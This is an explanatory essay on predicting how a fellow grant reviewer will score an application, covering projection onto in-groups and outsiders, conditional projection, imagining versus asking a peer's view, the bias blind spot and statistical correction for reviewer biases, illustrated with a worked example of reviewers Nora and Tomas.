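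Uncertainty about the biases also widens the range of scores Nora should expect from Tomas. When she knew that they were equally strict, her forecast typically missed by 1.2 points. With biases estimated from eight scores each, it typically misses by about 1.3, so his score should fall between 4 and 6.5 about two-thirds of the time. Most of her uncertainty comes from the particular application, and a longer record of his scores wouldn't remove it.

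### Whether people adjust for who the peer is

People project less onto outsiders than onto members of their own group. In Robbins and Krueger's meta-analysis of 48 studies, as reported in Riketta and Sacramento's *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'* (2008), the average correlation between people's descriptions of themselves and of their own group was 0.46. For groups they didn't belong to, it was 0.13. Some of the studies, including one by Krueger and Zeiger in 1993, found no significant projection onto outsiders.

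In the formula, this means using a lower *r* for an outsider. That makes sense if outsiders' judgments follow one's own less closely, as the consumers' judgments did in Hoch's study of business students. But the correlations show only how similar people think others are to them, not whether people reduce their projection by the right amount.

Two experiments by Riketta and Sacramento suggest that people also respond to whether their group cooperates or competes with another, which is poor evidence of similarity. In one, 49 students in Tübingen rated themselves on pairs of opposite adjectives, and the groups were invented workgroups in a business. The other used real psychology departments at two universities. Participants judged the other group to be more like themselves when the two groups were described as cooperating rather than competing. In the second experiment, this effect didn't depend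 on how similar they thought the groups were.

Jones (2004), in *False consensus in social context*, found that perceived social distance helped explain why people project more onto their own group than onto others. Nora may therefore project much more onto a reviewer from a partner university than onto one from a rival, even if both score applications the same way. The reviewers' past scores would be better evidence than how close she feels to their universities.

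In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that people project onto others who seem similar to them and rely on group stereotypes for those who seem different. His studies supported the idea, but in four replications by Ishii and Takezawa (2017), reported in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, participants projected regardless of how similar the other person seemed.

Sened, Phan and Thornton (2024), in *Disentangling the effects of similarity, familiarity, and liking on social inference strategies*, report results closer to Ames's. Their 1,136 participants guessed the beliefs and preferences of celebrities, invented people and their own acquaintances. They relied more on self-knowledge when the person seemed similar to them, more on stereotypes when the person seemed different, and more on what they knew about the individual when the person was familiar. People probably shift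 between these sources to some extent, but the failed replications suggest that they don't do so reliably.

Participants also projected more onto people they liked. Nora may enjoy Tomas's company without reason to think he scores as she does, so liking him is probably a source of error.

The formula shows why a forecaster should rely more on group knowledge as similarity falls. The group's usual score is *m* + *b*₂, and Nora's own assessment moves the forecast away from it by an amount that depends on the reliability, *r*. In the example, she forecasts 5.25 when *r* is 0.5, about 4.9 when it is 0.25, and 4.5, the score Tomas usually gives, when it is zero. She should normally use both sources, since even a peer from a distant field will notice some of the same strengths and weaknesses.

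### When the peer's choice is already known

Nora may know which of two applications Tomas preferred without knowing how highly he rated either. Orhun and Urminsky (2013), in *Conditional Projection*, studied how people estimate such ratings. Before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked voters to rate Barack Obama and John McCain and to estimate how each candidate's supporters rated both men.

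Voters assumed that the other side felt about its candidate much as they felt about their own. Obama voters who were especially enthusiastic about Obama tended to think McCain voters were especially enthusiastic about McCain, and those who thought fairly well of McCain tended to think McCain voters thought fairly well of Obama. Orhun and Urminsky call this conditional projection. In a survey of 351 registered voters, each extra point people gave the candidate they had rejected went with an extra 0.39 points in their estimate of how the other side rated the candidate it had rejected. The corresponding figure for estimates of fellow supporters was 0.57.

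An experiment with 89 students and two campus postcards shows that people's own ratings can cause this. Students who expected to justify their choice rated the postcard they rejected 4.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for other students. They also gave lower estimates of how people who had chosen the opposite postcard rated the one *they* had rejected (3.8 against 4.3). All the students were estimating the ratings of people who had not had to give reasons, so expecting to justify their own choice changed their estimates without giving them any information about those people.

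Most people seem not to notice that they are doing this. In a similar study with posters, 85% of participants did not mention their own preferences when they explained their estimates for people who had chosen the other poster. When the researchers offered them four descriptions of how those people had decided, 63% chose the one in which the others' preferences were analogous to their own.

Orhun and Urminsky don't say whether conditional projection is a mistake. It can be reasonable when people's preferences differ but are about equally strong. It is less suitable when two people judge the quality of the same work, because one person's high score is then evidence that the other will also find merit in it.

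Suppose Nora gives application A an 8 and application B a 4. With an average of 5 and a reliability of 0.5, her best forecasts of Tomas's scores are 6.5 for A and 4.5 for B. She then learns that he prefers B. He probably scored B only a little higher, since her own scores are evidence that A is better. If scores follow a bell curve and the reviewers' errors on the two applications are unrelated, her forecasts should now be about 5.9 for B and 5.1 for A. She would exaggerate the difference if she assumed that he feels about B exactly as she feels about A and forecast an 8 for B and a 4 for A.

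### Imagining the peer's view and asking for it

People often advise one another to imagine the other person's point of view. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, found that most people expect this to help them understand others. Of 336 people who read about tests of understanding others, 68% predicted that participants would do better if they imagined the other person's point of view.

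In 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues tested the advice to imagine the other person's view. Participants did tasks such as identifying emotions from photographs, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's opinions. Following the advice did not consistently improve accuracy, and on some measures it made people less accurate. They relied less on their own perspective, but what they used instead was no better.

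The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking for it. In 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements on a seven-point scale. One group of predictors received no particular advice. A second group spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. A third spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements. The partners answered in conversation, so the predictors still had to work out which number each answer meant.

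| Method | Correlation between predicted and actual answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular advice | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Unsurprisingly, people in the experiment predicted their partner's answers better after hearing them. Those who tried to imagine their partner's view gained no accuracy from it, even after ten years together, yet they thought they had done slightly better than people who hadn't tried. Predictors in every group greatly overestimated their accuracy. *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on how people understand one another's minds, also recommends getting the other person's view directly, and observes that people seem largely unable to tell when their method is working.

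Some predictors could ask about only half the statements. They did better on those but no better on the rest, because the researchers had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated. Nora should therefore ask Tomas about things that affect many applications. If she asks how much a weak budget matters to him, or what he means by "innovative", she can use the answer for every application they share, not just one project. She should ask before either of them has read the current applications, so that neither affects the other's assessment.

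Earlier studies sometimes seemed to show that imagining another person's view improves accuracy. Eyal and colleagues point out that researchers often chose pairs they knew would disagree, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. Anything that makes people project less will help in those cases, even if it gives them no insight into the other person. For people who tend to agree, as Hoch's married couples did, projecting less can make predictions worse.

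### Knowing the peer well

Nora might expect to forecast Tomas better if she has known him for years. One experiment in *Perspective Mistaking* compared people predicting their partner's answers to 21 statements with people predicting a stranger's. Among those not told to imagine the other person's view, people predicting a partner got 4.6 answers exactly right on average, and people predicting a stranger got 3.4. Random guessing on the seven-point scale would average 3.

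Familiarity increased confidence far more than accuracy. People predicting a partner thought they had 13.4 answers right, compared with 8.3 for people predicting a stranger, but they actually got only about one more right.

Exact matches are a demanding test, and partners did much better by correlation (0.33 against 0.07). So familiarity helps, particularly in judging which statements the other person will like more than others. But it can also make people too confident in a narrow range. If Nora has known Tomas for ten years, she should use what she remembers of his scores, but set the width of her range by how often her past forecasts of him were right.

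### Biases that are easier to see in other people

To use the formula, Nora has to estimate her own bias as well as Tomas's, and she will probably find his easier to see. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people readily detect many kinds of bias in others while denying them in themselves.

They trace this partly to what they call naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they really are. Someone with this conviction expects other reasonable people with the same information to agree. When they don't, she looks for something about them that explains it, such as self-interest or pressure from their friends.

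People also check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts, but Pronin and colleagues point out that they seldom notice a bias this way. Nora will find sound reasons for her score and conclude that she was fair. She is less inclined to accept Tomas's account of his own fairness, though he checked the same way. Pronin and colleagues reject the idea that people hold this double standard only to protect their self-esteem, so a modest reviewer may hold it too.

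In the earlier example, a reviewer with this blind spot would attribute the whole one-point gap to Tomas's severity and forecast 5.0 instead of 5.25. The larger risk is that she infers a nonexistent bias from very little evidence. If biases are typically half a point and a single score from Tomas is three points below the scheme's average, she should lower her estimate of his bias by only a third of a point, because one score justifies attributing only a ninth of the gap to bias.

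Nora should therefore estimate both biases from records, using the same method for each. A funder could make this easier by telling reviewers how their average score compares with other people's scores for the same applications. Warning reviewers about bias probably won't be enough, since a warning did not reduce projection in Krueger and Clement's study.

### Setting one's own preferences aside

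Marketing managers have to predict the preferences of customers who often differ from them in income, age and taste. *Why Marketers Fail to Understand Their Customers* (2022) reports six studies of 714 marketing executives, in which even highly trained professionals confused their own preferences with their customers'. One marketer told the researchers that when colleagues discuss what customers want, they most often begin with "I would want".

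Herzog and colleagues found that trying to ignore one's own preferences can backfire for managers who are unsure of them. Baucum and Yoo (2022), in *Overcoming Personal Bias in Marketing Management*, explain why. A manager first predicts what customers want, then asks herself whether her own preferences have affected the prediction. If she knows exactly what she prefers, she can spot its influence and remove it. If she is unsure, she can't tell, but she believes she has dealt with the problem because she asked the question.

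Imagining the customer can also increase projection. In an experiment described in an article from Imperial College London, half of a group of marketing managers had to describe a typical consumer and imagine that person's reactions to a product or an advertisement. They projected their own preferences more than the managers who weren't asked to do this. In the experiments with couples, imagining the other person slightly reduced projection, if it had any effect. The results may differ because people know many facts about their spouses, whereas a "typical consumer" is vague enough for managers to fill in from their own tastes.

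Giving managers data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In two of the studies by Herzog and colleagues, managers relied more on market research that matched their own preferences and tended to ignore research that didn't. Nora could do the same with Tomas's record. If she already expects him to like an application, she may remember the three similar projects he praised and forget the five he marked down.

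Nora can partly guard against projection by calculating her forecast. She could write down her own score before thinking about Tomas, so that she has a definite figure to correct even if she is unsure of it. She could then adjust that figure for his biases, which she or the funder would have calculated from all his relevant scores before she saw the application. No one seems to have tested whether this reduces projection, but Nora would no longer have to sense how far her preferences have affected her forecast, which is where the managers went wrong.

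### When a known background should move the forecast

Knowing a peer's background is useful if it shows how he usually scores applications like this one. Suppose Tomas is an economist, and economists have scored applications of this kind 0.4 points lower than other reviewers who read the same ones. Nora can use −0.4 as her starting estimate of his bias. As she sees more of his scores, she should gradually rely on them instead of the average for economists.

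The table continues the example in which Nora gives a 7 and is half a point lenient. It assumes that economists' biases vary as much as other reviewers' do, typically by half a point.

| What Nora knows about Tomas | Estimate of his bias | Forecast of his score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.75 |
| He is an economist | −0.4 | 5.35 |
| He is an economist, and his last 8 scores averaged 1 point low | −0.7 | 5.05 |
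| He is an economist, and his last 24 scores averaged 1 point low | −0.85 | 4.90 |

If Nora knows that Tomas comes from another field but not how people in that field score, she has no reason to raise or lower her forecast on that basis. But if she expects his scores to follow hers less closely, she should move her forecast toward the average and widen the range.

If Tomas has worked with the proposed instrument and Nora hasn't, his extra knowledge, like the report from the laboratory visit, gives her no reason to raise or lower her forecast of his score. But if she knew that specialists in the instrument usually think less of such proposals than other reviewers do, she could lower her forecast, and she should also consider lowering her own score.

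The correction is worth making only if the biases are large enough. If Nora is half a point lenient and Tomas half a point harsh, a forecast that ignores both biases will typically miss by 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 for one that corrects for them. If each bias is only 0.2 points, the typical miss is 1.26 with no correction and 1.22 with a perfect one. When the biases are this small, Nora would gain little by studying Tomas's record, and she might make her forecast worse if she mistook a run of low scores for a bias.

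Small corrections matter more when forecasting a verdict. Suppose Tomas supports funding for anything he would score at 6 or above. Without correction, Nora forecasts a 6 and gives him an even chance of supporting the application. Correcting for biases of half a point each lowers her forecast to 5.25 and the chance of his support to about 28%. Even biases of 0.2 points each would lower the chance to about 40%, so Nora should no longer count on his vote.
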